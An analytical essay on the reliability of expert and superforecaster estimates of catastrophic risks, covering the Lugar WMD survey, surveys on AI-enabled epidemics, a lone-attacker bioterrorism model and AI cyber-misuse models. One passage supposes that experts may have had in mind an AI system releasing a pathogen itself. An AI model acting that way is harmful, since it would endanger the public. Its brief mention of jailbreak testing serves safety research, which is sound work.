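*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of the attacks Lugar asked about has happened. For the chemical attack, that result depends on the wording, since a looser question about "a major chemical attack" would have resolved as yes. The Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin in 2013, but Lugar had asked only about terrorists. Insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs carrying chlorine in 2007, but the explosions caused most of the deaths.

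Booker and colleagues conclude that the experts predicted poorly, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Lugar estimated from the answers that the combined risk of some such attack was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten, which still leaves a 30% chance of a decade with none. A writer at Arms Control Wonk (2009) supposed that the five-year estimates could be valid only if 2010 turned out very gruesome, but a 50% forecast means that five years without an attack are as likely as five years with one.

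When comparing the forecasts with the outcome, Booker and colleagues also labelled only the experts who answered exactly zero as "correct", so an expert who said 5% counts as wrong. Their comparison gives an 82% chance of no attack in ten years for both chemical weapons and dirty bombs, but by their own formula these figures should be 74% for chemical weapons and 67% for dirty bombs. When they instead updated the survey's answers to account for the years without an attack, the mean probability of a nuclear attack within five years fell only from 16.4% to 12.8%.

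Brier scores, where lower is better, are just as fragile here. On the four ten-year questions, the mean forecasts score 0.111, while answering 1% each time would have scored 0.0001, which appears far better. If there had been a single major biological attack, the senator's experts would have scored better, at 0.198 against 0.245.

Another part of the survey does show a serious error. Lugar also asked how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. For the next 20 years, 46 of 63 respondents said between four and ten, and only three said fewer than two. The right answer was at most one, North Korea, which tested its first device in 2006 but had already declared itself a nuclear power before Lugar published. Unlike a probability for a single event, a count can be plainly wrong. The experts had largely agreed on this one, so their agreement did not indicate accuracy.

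Several features of the survey could have raised its estimates. Lugar and his staff chose the experts, and he wanted to draw attention to the problem. Critics cited by Booker and colleagues add that people who worry about a threat are more likely to become specialists in it, and that greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. Many respondents may also have written 50% to mean they had no idea. About 12% of attack estimates fell between 50% and 59%, compared with roughly 4% in each neighbouring band.

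Lugar warned readers that the survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues class 105 of 119 later documents that cite it as uncritical, including 15 that expressed doubts but still used its numbers. Similar forecasts continued. The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* reports that in December 2008 a commission set up by Congress predicted that terrorists were likely to attack somewhere in the world with biological or nuclear weapons within five years. The closest event that followed was a few letters laced with the poison ricin, which killed nobody.

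Defenders of such forecasts can reply that the warnings worked. Governments spent heavily on securing weapons material, partly through a programme that Lugar had co-founded, and this may have prevented some attacks. Nobody can test this either, because nobody knows what would have happened after 2005 without the precautions. Forecasters can at least state in advance whether their estimates are based on the assumption that governments will respond.

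### Attackers who adapt

For its 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment, the US Department of Homeland Security modelled an attack as a long chain of events, from the choice of a pathogen to the number of casualties, and had experts estimate the probabilities along the chain. A National Academies committee reviewed the work in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008) and advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment before correcting its flaws.

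The committee's main objection was that fixed probabilities treat terrorists' choices like equipment failures. Suppose experts say that attackers would pick pathogen A with probability 60% and pathogen B with 40%, and the government then stockpiles a vaccine against A. With fixed probabilities, the vaccine would appear to prevent up to 60% of attacks, although attackers who hear about it can switch to B. The same objection applies to models of AI misuse that hold the chance of an attempt constant while developers add safeguards and criminals look for ways around them.

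JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, argued in *Rare Events* (2009) that nobody can validate a predictive model of an event that has never occurred, and that nobody should rely on an unvalidated model. Reactor analysts can partly answer this objection because they can validate parts of a model even when they can't validate all of it. For an AI-enabled epidemic, this works for the laboratory steps but not for the chance that somebody tries to cause one. Colson and Cooke, who advocate elicitation, accept that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. Their ideal subject for elicitation is the toxicity of a new substance in humans, because experts can start from tests on other organisms.

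### Why good calibration may not carry over

The survey of AI-enabled epidemics mentioned earlier produced two median estimates of the yearly risk, 0.3% and 1.5%. If the risk stays constant, the probability of ten years without an epidemic is 0.997¹⁰, or 97.0%, under the lower estimate and 0.985¹⁰, or 86.0%, under the higher one. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore favour the lower estimate by a ratio of only 97.0 to 86.0, or 1.13 to 1. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely to be right should end up 53% confident in the lower one.

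For fairly strong evidence, say a ratio of 20 to 1, the number of quiet years n must satisfy

(0.997/0.985)ⁿ = 20

which gives n = ln 20 / ln(0.997/0.985), or about 247 years. An epidemic would be more informative than a quiet year, since it would favour the higher figure by 5 to 1, but nobody wants to learn that way.

The reactor analysts partly avoided this problem because they could observe about 100 reactors at once, whereas epidemic history accumulates only one year at a time. A forecasting platform also partly avoids it, by pooling many unrelated events. If 1,000 such events each have a 0.3% chance, about three should happen. If each has a 1.5% chance, about 15 should, which is easy to tell apart from three. A million forecasts can therefore show whether traders are calibrated on small probabilities in general, but not whether their number is right for one particular event that differs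 from the rest.

The usual scoring rule, the Brier score, makes matters worse because it hardly rewards forecasters for getting very small probabilities right. If the true chance of an event is 1.5%, forecasting 0.3% adds (0.015 − 0.003)², or 0.000144, to the expected penalty. Forecasting 50% when the true chance is 60% adds 0.01, about 70 times as much. A superforecaster could therefore reach the top of a tournament while being wrong about very small probabilities by a factor of five. A logarithmic rule, which penalises a forecaster by −ln of the probability given to whatever happened, treats the two errors more alike, adding about 0.012 and 0.020 to the expected penalty. Organisers who care about catastrophes have good reason to prefer it, though separating skill from luck still takes hundreds of resolved questions.

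People become calibrated by making forecasts and learning the results. On ordinary questions, they can also start from a base rate, such as how often incumbents win. An unprecedented event offers neither feedback nor an agreed base rate, so forecasters fall back on general views about technology and human nature. Those views may be shared across a whole profession, in which case adding more experts won't cancel the error, as happened with forecasts of the number of new nuclear states. The same doubt applies to AI forecasters, which now match the best humans on ordinary questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) identifies the next problem as understanding how this success declines on other kinds of questions.

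Skilled forecasters' record in other fields is a reason to listen to them about unprecedented events, but that reason weakens as the events differ more from those they were tested on, and nobody knows how quickly. None of this shows that they forecast unprecedented events badly.

### Indirect checks

Organisers can still test some of what goes into a forecast, for example by asking about things that should happen first if a given view is correct. Someone who expects AI to enable an epidemic soon can predict when AI systems will pass a test of laboratory troubleshooting, or whether companies that sell synthetic DNA will start to screen every order. Repeated errors on such questions are a good reason to give a forecaster less weight on the steps those questions cover.

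Success on short-range questions is weak evidence that a panel's longer-range forecasts are accurate. In Lugar's survey, 65 of 83 experts expected one or two new nuclear states within five years, which was right as of 2010 if North Korea is counted. The same panel's forecasts for 10 and 20 years were far too high.

Near-term questions also have to be precise enough to settle. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that it often could not score old long-range forecasts. For example, one 1964 prediction was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. The Forecasting Research Institute planned for later scoring in its 2022 tournament of 169 domain experts and superforecasters. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that the institute asked short-term questions alongside the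 long-term ones, partly to find out whether the more accurate forecasters held different views of the risk of human extinction.

A coherence test checks whether a person's answers contradict one another. In the Lugar table, the median for a chemical attack is 15% over both five and ten years, as if the second five years carried no risk. But different people may have skipped each question, so the medians alone can't show that anyone was inconsistent. Averages can mislead too. Booker and colleagues inferred from the averages that the experts' ten-year estimates were too low for their five-year ones. But suppose one expert sees no risk and another sees a 50% risk in every five-year period. Their ten-year answers should be 0% and 75%, which average 37.5%. Extending their average five-year answer of 25% to ten years gives 43.75%, so the averages seem inconsistent even though each expert is consistent.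 The test requires comparing each person's own answers, which is one reason to publish individual answers without names.

A coherent forecaster may still be badly wrong. Someone who puts the annual risk at one in a billion, and correctly calculates the risk over longer periods from that figure, passes every coherence test even if the true risk is much higher.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), by Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, proposes a way to score forecasts on questions that will never have an answer, or not for decades. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters working on the same question, and scores better the closer the prediction is. If both groups try to be accurate and cannot coordinate, forecasters can usually best predict the other group's median by carefully estimating the true answer. In tests on questions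 with known answers, forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for closeness to the true answer.

The method gives people a reason to work hard on a question that nobody can grade, and it produces a score within days. It also rewards shared mistakes. If Lugar had used it in 2005, an expert who privately expected only one new nuclear state in ten years would have scored best by predicting the panel's median of four. The trials can't rule this out for catastrophes because they used answerable questions, on which skilled forecasters mostly converge near the truth. Organisers can reduce this problem by collecting each person's own belief separately from their prediction about the others.

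The remaining check is whether experts change their estimates as they said they would. Suppose an expert gives a 20% probability that novices with an AI system can complete a difficult laboratory step, and says that a planned trial is three times as likely to succeed if they can as if they cannot. A success should then triple the expert's odds from 1:4 to 3:4, raising the probability to 43%. If the trial succeeds and the expert stays at 20%, either the original estimate or the stated view of the trial did not reflect what the expert believed. Steady drift is also a warning sign, because a panel whose estimate rises every year, with each rise predictable from the last, should have given a higher number at the start.

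A forecaster can revise an estimate correctly even if the starting estimate was wrong. If the forecasters who began at 0.3% and 1.5% both see evidence that triples the odds, they move to about 0.9% and 4.4%. Both revisions are correct, but the estimates are still almost five times apart.

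## Surveys of experts and superforecasters on AI-enabled epidemics

The estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% a year come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey that Williams, Righetti and colleagues published in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, called it the largest study yet of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. The institute asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic was in 2028, how the risk would change if AI gained certain abilities, and how much safeguards would then reduce it.

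### The 2025 study

The researchers looked for specialists at leading molecular biology laboratories, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of the 46 specialists who took part, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone and 8 in laboratory biology alone. The superforecasters had qualified as such through geopolitical tournaments. According to TIME, both groups answered between December 2024 and February 2025.

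Participants first estimated the likelihood in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. This unconditional estimate is the study's baseline. Participants then considered thirteen scenarios about AI capabilities, each supposing that a test in the first quarter of 2026 had produced a particular result. In one, an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting failed experiments.

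| Scenario | Median expert estimate for 2028 | Roughly one year in |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 333 |
| AI matches the best virologist team on the test | 1.5% | 67 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% | 80 |
| The same, with model safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 250 |

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's post announcing the study, describes the superforecasters' results as similar. Most participants expected AI to reach these abilities between 2030 and 2040, although a model had already matched the virologists by April 2025.

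The median for the influenza scenario is slightly lower than the median for the virology test. This is surprising because the influenza scenario assumes that half of non-experts succeed in making a virus, while good advice on failed experiments is only a step towards making one. The difference is a quarter of a percentage point, which may be noise in a panel of 46. Experts may also have taken the virology test as a sign of how capable AI would be at everything else. In either case, the medians are a poor guide to which ability is more dangerous.

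### What counts as a human-caused epidemic

Both 0.3% and 1.5% are probabilities of any human-caused epidemic, with or without AI, so the 1.5% includes epidemics that would have happened anyway. The difference, about 1.2 percentage points, is the increase associated with the AI ability. For an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, that is at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year.

"Human-caused" is also broader than terrorism. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues explain that the phrase, as used in a later survey by the same institute, covers both accidental and intentional releases. The summary of the July 2025 study uses the same phrase without restricting it to attacks, so the 0.3% probably includes laboratory accidents.

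Including accidents changes the reference class. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) lists the 1977 influenza pandemic, which by one estimate killed about 700,000 people, as a possible accidental release. Counting it as one human-caused epidemic in the 75 years to 2025 gives a starting rate of 1.3% a year, about four times the experts' baseline. An analyst who accepts only proven cases might count none. Two experts who agree about AI and terrorism could therefore give very different baselines because they disagree about whether to count the 1977 pandemic.

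A disputed origin would also make the forecast hard to score, as the argument over COVID-19 suggests. For a question on laboratory leaks in its 2022 tournament, the institute planned to weight each outbreak by a panel's estimate of the probability that it had escaped from a laboratory, so a 30% chance would count as 0.3 of an event.

### What the medians leave out

The institute's chart draws a 95% confidence interval around each expert median. The interval shows how far the median might move if the researchers surveyed another group recruited in the same way, but a reader could easily mistake it for the range of opinion. With 46 answers ranked by size, a standard interval of this kind runs from about the 17th to the 30th, which leaves out roughly two-thirds of the experts.

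Parry and colleagues' survey shows more clearly how much forecasters disagree. It asked 77 forecasters, 30 of them superforecasters, about almost the same event in 2028, except that an outbreak causing $1 trillion in damage also counted. The median forecast was again 0.3%. But a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less, and another quarter said 1% or more, so even the middle half of the forecasts spanned a 200-fold range.

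The median also doesn't show how high the highest answers were, and a government planning for catastrophes needs to know whether anyone on the panel said 10% and why.

A median may even be far from almost everyone's answer. Righetti, who was building a six-parameter model of bioterrorism, found that both experts' and superforecasters' answers formed two clusters when a survey asked whether any known virus design could credibly start an epidemic. The wording partly caused this split, since some participants who answered above 95% cited past pandemic strains, such as the one behind COVID-19, which would not necessarily cause a new pandemic today. Righetti gave the answers little weight.

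The headline question counts an epidemic that kills 110,000 people the same as one that kills 100 million. Righetti also asked participants in the July 2025 study how many people such an epidemic might kill. They thought tolls above 100 million were far less likely than the history of natural epidemics implies, and the specialists were especially doubtful.

According to the institute's summary, the median expert puts the risk at 0.3% and raises it to 1.5%. This wording could also mislead readers, because it implies that one person gave both answers, when the two medians may come from different experts.

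| | Baseline | If AI passes the test | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert X | 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 times |
| Expert Y | 0.3% | 0.3% | none |
| Expert Z | 2% | 2% | none |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | none |

The median rises fivefold, although two of the three experts think the AI ability makes no difference. The real answers were surely less extreme than this. Still, readers would need each expert's own increase, not just the two group medians, to know how many experts expect AI to matter.

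### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal effect

TIME reported the study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict", which changes "epidemic" to "pandemic" and presents a conditional forecast as a causal effect. The 1.5% is the risk in futures where AI passes the test. Those futures may also differ in other ways that affect the risk, so the forecast doesn't measure how much the risk would change if AI gained the ability and everything else stayed the same.

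Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert imagines 100 equally likely futures, 20 with fast AI progress and 80 with slow progress. The yearly risk of an epidemic is 2% in the fast futures and 0.2% in the slow ones, and the difference is unrelated to virology advice. AI passes the test in 15 of the fast futures and 5 of the slow ones.

Risk if AI passes = (15 × 2% + 5 × 0.2%) / 20 = 1.55%

Risk if it does not = (5 × 2% + 75 × 0.2%) / 80 = 0.31%

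The expert should report a fivefold difference because passing the test is evidence that AI progress is fast, even though the ability it measures causes no epidemics in this example.

The ability probably causes some of the increase. Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the study, told TIME that safety experts had long seen troubleshooting as a significant bottleneck for terrorist groups. But a future in which AI matches top virologists by early 2026 would probably also differ in other ways by 2028. For instance, AI systems would be better at planning, and more people would have access to capable ones. Righetti makes the related point that crossing such a threshold might be a warning sign of a wider trend.

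The conditional forecast could also be lower than the risk from the ability alone, if experts expected an early pass to alarm governments and companies into tightening their defences.

Which quantity matters depends on the decision. Someone who has just learned that a model passed the test and wants to know how worried to be needs the conditional forecast, because the result is also evidence of other changes that tend to accompany it. A developer deciding whether to remove troubleshooting advice from a model needs the causal effect, because removing the advice would leave those other changes in place. A survey could get closer to the causal effect by asking for pairs of forecasts in which general AI progress is the same and only the troubleshooting ability differs.

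The baseline also complicates the comparison slightly because it already includes the possibility that AI passes. An expert who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes cannot consistently put the chance of a pass above 20%, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If the chance of a pass is 5%, the risk without one is about 0.24%, and the increase is about sixfold rather than fivefold.

Once AI has passed, such an expert should move to 1.5%, unless other news lowers the estimate. Parry and colleagues' panel gave a median of 0.3% months after a model had matched the virologists. That panel had a different make-up, so its answer does not show that any expert failed to update as promised, but it is a reason to be cautious about quoting 1.5% as what experts now believe.

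### The estimates for safeguards

For the safeguard questions, participants assumed that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. They then considered two sets of measures. The first required developers of the most capable models to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and to protect the models against jailbreaks (attempts to get round their refusals). In the second, major economies required companies that make custom DNA and similar molecules to check their customers and screen orders for anything suspicious. TIME noted that no law at the time required these companies to screen.

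With both sets in place, the median in the 50% scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. In the 10% scenario, the median also fell close to the baseline.

The risk with safeguards should be compared with the risk in a world that has DNA screening but lacks the AI ability. Screening DNA orders would also stop some attackers who never use AI, so it should lower the baseline as well. If screening alone cut the baseline to 0.1%, a remaining risk of 0.4% would mean that AI had still quadrupled the risk, not that safeguards had nearly cancelled its effect.

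These estimates are conditional forecasts too. Governments might pass a screening law only after a near miss, for example, and a world that has just had one is probably more dangerous than a world that has not. The estimates also depend on how well each expert expected the measures to work. Keeping future models private does not stop people from using copies of weights that a developer has already published.

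Participants estimated a risk that nobody has measured, then estimated how much untried safeguards would reduce it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that calibration training and a structured way of drawing out disagreement are especially important because there is no record of attacks to consult.

Researchers can test some of these safeguards by trying to jailbreak a model, or by placing harmless test orders with DNA companies and counting how many get through. Such tests would show whether a safeguard holds against one attempt, but not whether a determined attacker would give up or look for another supplier. The predicted drop to 0.4% is a reason to try these safeguards, but it is weak support for releasing a dangerous model on the assumption that they will work.

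### Who answered

A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *there is minimal quality data on expert concern on engineered pandemics*, points out that the researchers invited about 1,500 experts and only 46, or 3%, completed the survey. The researchers had told participants to expect it to take 5 to 15 hours. The post concludes that nobody should change their views much because of the results.

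The panel may well be more worried about AI and bioweapons than biologists in general, because people who spend two working days on a survey about the subject probably already think it is important, and some participants came from workshops devoted to it. The superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their record in geopolitical forecasting, gave similar answers. This makes it less likely that recruitment alone produced the increase, though people who accept a long survey on this topic may still differ from those who decline.

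The post favors a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues, in which 13 of the 25 biosecurity experts approached took part. They were seriously concerned about engineered pathogens, but slightly more concerned about natural ones. The response rate is far higher than in the 2025 survey, but 13 specialists don't represent the field either, and a level of concern cannot be converted into a yearly probability. A ten-minute questionnaire sent to the other 1,454 people on the 2025 list might have been more informative than either survey, because it would have shown how the 46 participants differed from the rest.

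### The 2022 tournament

Experts and superforecasters had disagreed much more three years earlier, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others of their own type. The organisers then merged groups of superforecasters with groups of experts for more debate, and everyone could revise their answers at each stage.

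Bridget Williams and the institute reported the biological results in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The tournament asked for the chance that natural or engineered pathogens would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The biorisk experts' medians came to 1.01%, more than 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012%.

Only seven of the fourteen biorisk experts who began the tournament answered the final survey. Eight of the fourteen were graduate students, and the institute had recruited partly through organisations concerned with existential risk. With seven answers, the median for each question is one person's forecast. *The Returns to Science* nevertheless treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe, while accepting that its forecasts may be wrong. The tournament may have been the best source available in 2023, but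 anyone using it still has to choose between two estimates that differ by a factor of 80.

The participants' reasons are little help in making that choice. The organisers left the questions on extinction and catastrophe out of the main tournament and collected no written arguments on them, because they feared that discussing how pathogens might kill most of humanity would produce dangerous information. Their caution is understandable, but it meant that participants did not exchange reasons, as elicitation protocols depend on them doing, on the questions where the groups disagreed most.

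Teams recorded arguments about less extreme events, although the summaries do not separate experts' reasons from superforecasters'. For natural outbreaks that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, teams most often started from a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20–24% chance by 2100. They then adjusted upward for travel and population density, and downward for vaccines and public health. Most teams ended with a forecast below the historical rate.

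Forecasters disagreed about which past biological weapons events to count when setting a starting rate. Some would include attempts and suspected uses, but most counted only events that would have met the terms of the question, which usually gave a rate of zero. The main exception was state use killing at least 1,000 people, where the rate was above zero because of Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War.

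Forecasters who raised their estimates mostly argued that technology would allow more people to make dangerous pathogens, and several thought that attack would be easier than defence. The sceptics replied that a contagious weapon is hard to aim and expensive to develop, and that states and terrorists have simpler ways to kill people. Others answered that a group wanting to kill everyone would not care about aiming it, and that a country without nuclear weapons might want one as a deterrent. Forecasters also disagreed about how hard it is to engineer a sufficiently lethal virus and how likely anyone would be to use it successfully.

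When the tournament asked about particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons by states or terrorists, the two groups gave fairly similar answers. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have reconciled their overall estimates with their estimates for each route, or that the experts may have had another route in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself. The organisers could have tested this by showing each expert the sum of their estimates for the individual routes and asking what made up the rest of their overall estimate.

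The agreement in 2025 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the two groups have resolved their earlier disagreement. The newer survey's question, about 100,000 deaths in a single year, is much closer to the earlier questions on particular routes than to the one on extinction by 2100. The two groups had hardly disagreed on the questions about particular routes.

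## Risk models filled in with expert estimates

The 2025 survey asked experts for the total risk of an epidemic, whereas a risk model calculates the total from separate factors. An analyst breaks the harm into factors, such as how many people could carry out an attack and how many of them would want to, finds a value for each and combines the values. Official statistics can supply a few of these values, such as the number of people with biology PhDs, but most of the others come from experts.

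Since experts give ranges, analysts usually combine the factors by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor from a distribution fitted to the expert's range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many thousands of times. The analyst then takes the median of the results and a 90% range, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

### A model of lone attackers

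Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), built such a model for epidemics that lone attackers start deliberately. "Lone" here includes groups of up to five people who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. The model has six factors:

Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with enough money to try.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory.
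- O is the share of those who could also do it in real conditions, without anyone stopping them.
- R is the rate at which such people try in a given year.
- E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, which Righetti defines as more than 10,000 deaths.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti compared the baseline with a future in which AI has passed two tests. In the first test, a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory. In the second, graduates use AI to help write attack plans that judges rate as satisfactory. The table shows the baseline values, with an arrow wherever AI changes them. The last row is the product of the four rows above it.

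| | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could also do it in real conditions (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a year, per million capable people (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an attack in a year | 0.59% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

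The chance of an attack by anyone is therefore about 0.8% a year at baseline and 5.6% with AI. Multiplying these by E, which is 20% in both cases, gives epidemic risks of 0.16% and 1.1%. Righetti's simulations produced almost the same figures, 0.15% and about 1.0%.

Righetti's summary tables label the row for O as the share of people who would still be "caught or otherwise stopped", but the numbers are success rates, according to the more detailed table they come from. Righetti also argues in the text that trained biologists are more likely to succeed. Taken literally, the label would mean that the police catch biologists more than twice as often as amateurs. A reader who believed the label and subtracted each figure from 100% would get nearly the same baseline risk, but a risk with AI of 2.7% instead of 1.1%.

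### Where the numbers come from

The estimates for A rest mostly on degree and income statistics. The 1% estimate for graduates' laboratory success comes from a smaller calculation about how long people keep trying. Righetti estimated that of the people who put in one month's effort, 32% would still be trying after three months and 8% after a year. In the 2025 survey, the median chance of success for a science graduate rose from 0.8% after three months to 7% after twelve. Most successes would therefore come from the few who keep going for a year. To raise the overall rate to 11%, AI would have to help the many who give up much sooner.

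The estimates of R, the rate of attempts, are the weakest. Righetti looked for past plotters who might have chosen a contagious agent if they could have made one, and got a rate of about 0.01 attempts a year per million graduates. The rate of publicly listed attempts on the lives of US presidents suggested about 0.1. Survey answers ranged from 0.01 to 100. Righetti thought some of the high answers came from people who had misread the question, so he gave the survey less weight and settled on 0.03. That may well be sensible, but the figure in the most disputed cell of the table is then Righetti's own estimate, based only partly on the experts' answers.

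The choice matters because R accounts for much of AI's effect in this model. Righetti assumed that more people would be tempted if attacks became easier, and so doubled R for graduates and everyone else. With R unchanged, the epidemic risk with AI would be 0.68% instead of 1.1%, so this assumption, which no laboratory trial could confirm, produces nearly half of the increase. Righetti left O unchanged even though AI helps with planning, assuming that the people newly enabled by AI would be less able on average and that this would roughly cancel the benefit.

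The model also divides the risk among groups of people, which a survey of the total could not do. At baseline, biologists with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the table. With AI, science graduates account for about 60%. If these estimates are right, checks on professional laboratories cover most of today's risk from lone attackers but would cover much less of it later.

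### Why the deaths do not multiply

The table's values reproduce the simulated probabilities but not the simulated deaths. Righetti puts D at 2.5 million. Multiplying that by 0.15% gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, but the reported figure is about 2,000. With AI, the product is about 26,000 and the reported figure is 14,000.

The discrepancy arises because the table mixes medians with something close to a mean. The simulated results are medians. Righetti's 90% range for D runs from 100,000 to 10 million deaths, and a lognormal distribution (a bell curve when drawn on a logarithmic scale) with that range has a median of

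√(100,000 × 10,000,000) = 1 million

but a mean of about 2.7 million, because a few enormous epidemics pull it up. With the median in place of 2.5 million, the product is 1,500, which is nearer to the reported 2,000.

Adding up groups causes a similar problem. In the simulations, the median chance of an attack was 0.35% for biologists, 0.1% for graduates and 0.05% for everyone else. These add up to 0.5%, but the median for all three groups combined was 1%. Each group's distribution has a long upper tail, so in many runs at least one group is far above its median, which raises the total.

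A government that wants to weigh deaths against the cost of preventing them should use the mean, because it fully accounts for rare disasters. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, their ranges imply means about four times the medians, or around 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and nearly 60,000 with AI. Righetti used the medians to estimate that AI would add about $100 billion a year in harm, from 12,000 extra deaths valued at $8.75 million each.

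Estimates of the average number of deaths in an epidemic depend heavily on very large epidemics that are extremely rare. Most of the estimates Righetti compared were between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduced them to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. In another scenario, where AI also helps attackers identify more dangerous viruses, the yearly risk of an epidemic rises only from about 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000.

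### What the reviewers thought

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. They read a draft that contained Righetti's estimates, then gave a low and a high value for every factor. An online calculator showed them the figure their values implied, which they could accept or replace. They could revise all their answers after reading one another's reasons. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.1% a year at baseline and 0.6% with AI, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

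This is close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had already seen Righetti's numbers, so anchoring may explain some of the agreement. Individual reviewers' estimates differed much more than the medians did, and for several factors their 90% ranges did not overlap. Among the six specialists, the median risk of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while the median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. If AI made epidemics three times as likely and no less deadly, expected deaths would at least triple too. The two medians probably come from different people, which may also be true in the larger survey.

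Righetti's 0.15% and the 0.3% from the 2025 survey do not show that lone attackers make up half of the risk, because the two estimates cover different events and no simple correction makes them comparable. The survey counted only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, ten times Righetti's threshold, which makes Righetti's figure higher by comparison. The survey also covered every human cause, not only lone attackers, which makes Righetti's figure lower.

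### Two readings of the same puzzles

Cyberattacks should suit risk models better, since there are records for some of the factors. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, began in March 2025 with the malware pilot described earlier, which covered one of the six steps in an attack on a large company. The estimate for an AI model that could solve the hardest puzzles ranged from 40% to 65%, and much of that range came from a disagreement between two discussion groups.

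Seven experts answered for all five puzzles, but Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misread the question, leaving five complete sets of answers. There were two groups, mainly to keep the discussions manageable. Both had the same materials but reached different conclusions about what the puzzles meant.

One group reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited technical skills, so an AI model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other group argued that real malware development is messier than these neat, isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of an AI model.

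After discussing the second-hardest puzzle, the experts within each group agreed more closely, but the two groups were further apart. The three remaining experts in the more worried group first said 40%, 55% and 60%, then 55%, 60% and 60%. The two in the other group began at 32% and 35% and both finished at 33%. The mean of the five final answers was 48%, a figure none of the experts had given.

A single group would probably have settled on one interpretation, and its narrow range of estimates would have looked like knowledge. Randomly splitting a panel and comparing the halves is an easy way to find out how much of the agreement within each half comes from discussion. Five people are too few to estimate how often this happens.

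Some of the disagreement came from gaps in the question. Experts asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve a puzzle every time or had solved it once. They had 15 minutes for each puzzle, including five for discussion, so they often had to decide these points themselves. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles would not help much. They preferred tests that resemble the real task, such as uplift trials, so that experts have less to guess.

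### Nine attack models and one human panel

SaferAI's larger study followed in December 2025. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by major states. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of attacks that represents the wider field.
2. Break each one into factors.
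3. Estimate every factor for attackers who have no useful AI, using incident data and case studies, and ask a specialist to check the values.
4. Choose tests that indicate how much an AI model could help.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if the AI could solve test tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

The result is a yearly sum of money:

Expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

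An attack passes through several stages, and the experts estimate the chance of completing each stage if the attacker has completed the one before. The chance of success is the product of these estimates. Murray and colleagues used Cybench and BountyBench for the tests. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. A full set for one attack was 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. Each estimate needed a range and a reason, and the IDEA protocol required two rounds. Because of this workload, the panel covered only one of the nine attacks, in which moderately capable criminals hold a small company's data to ransom.

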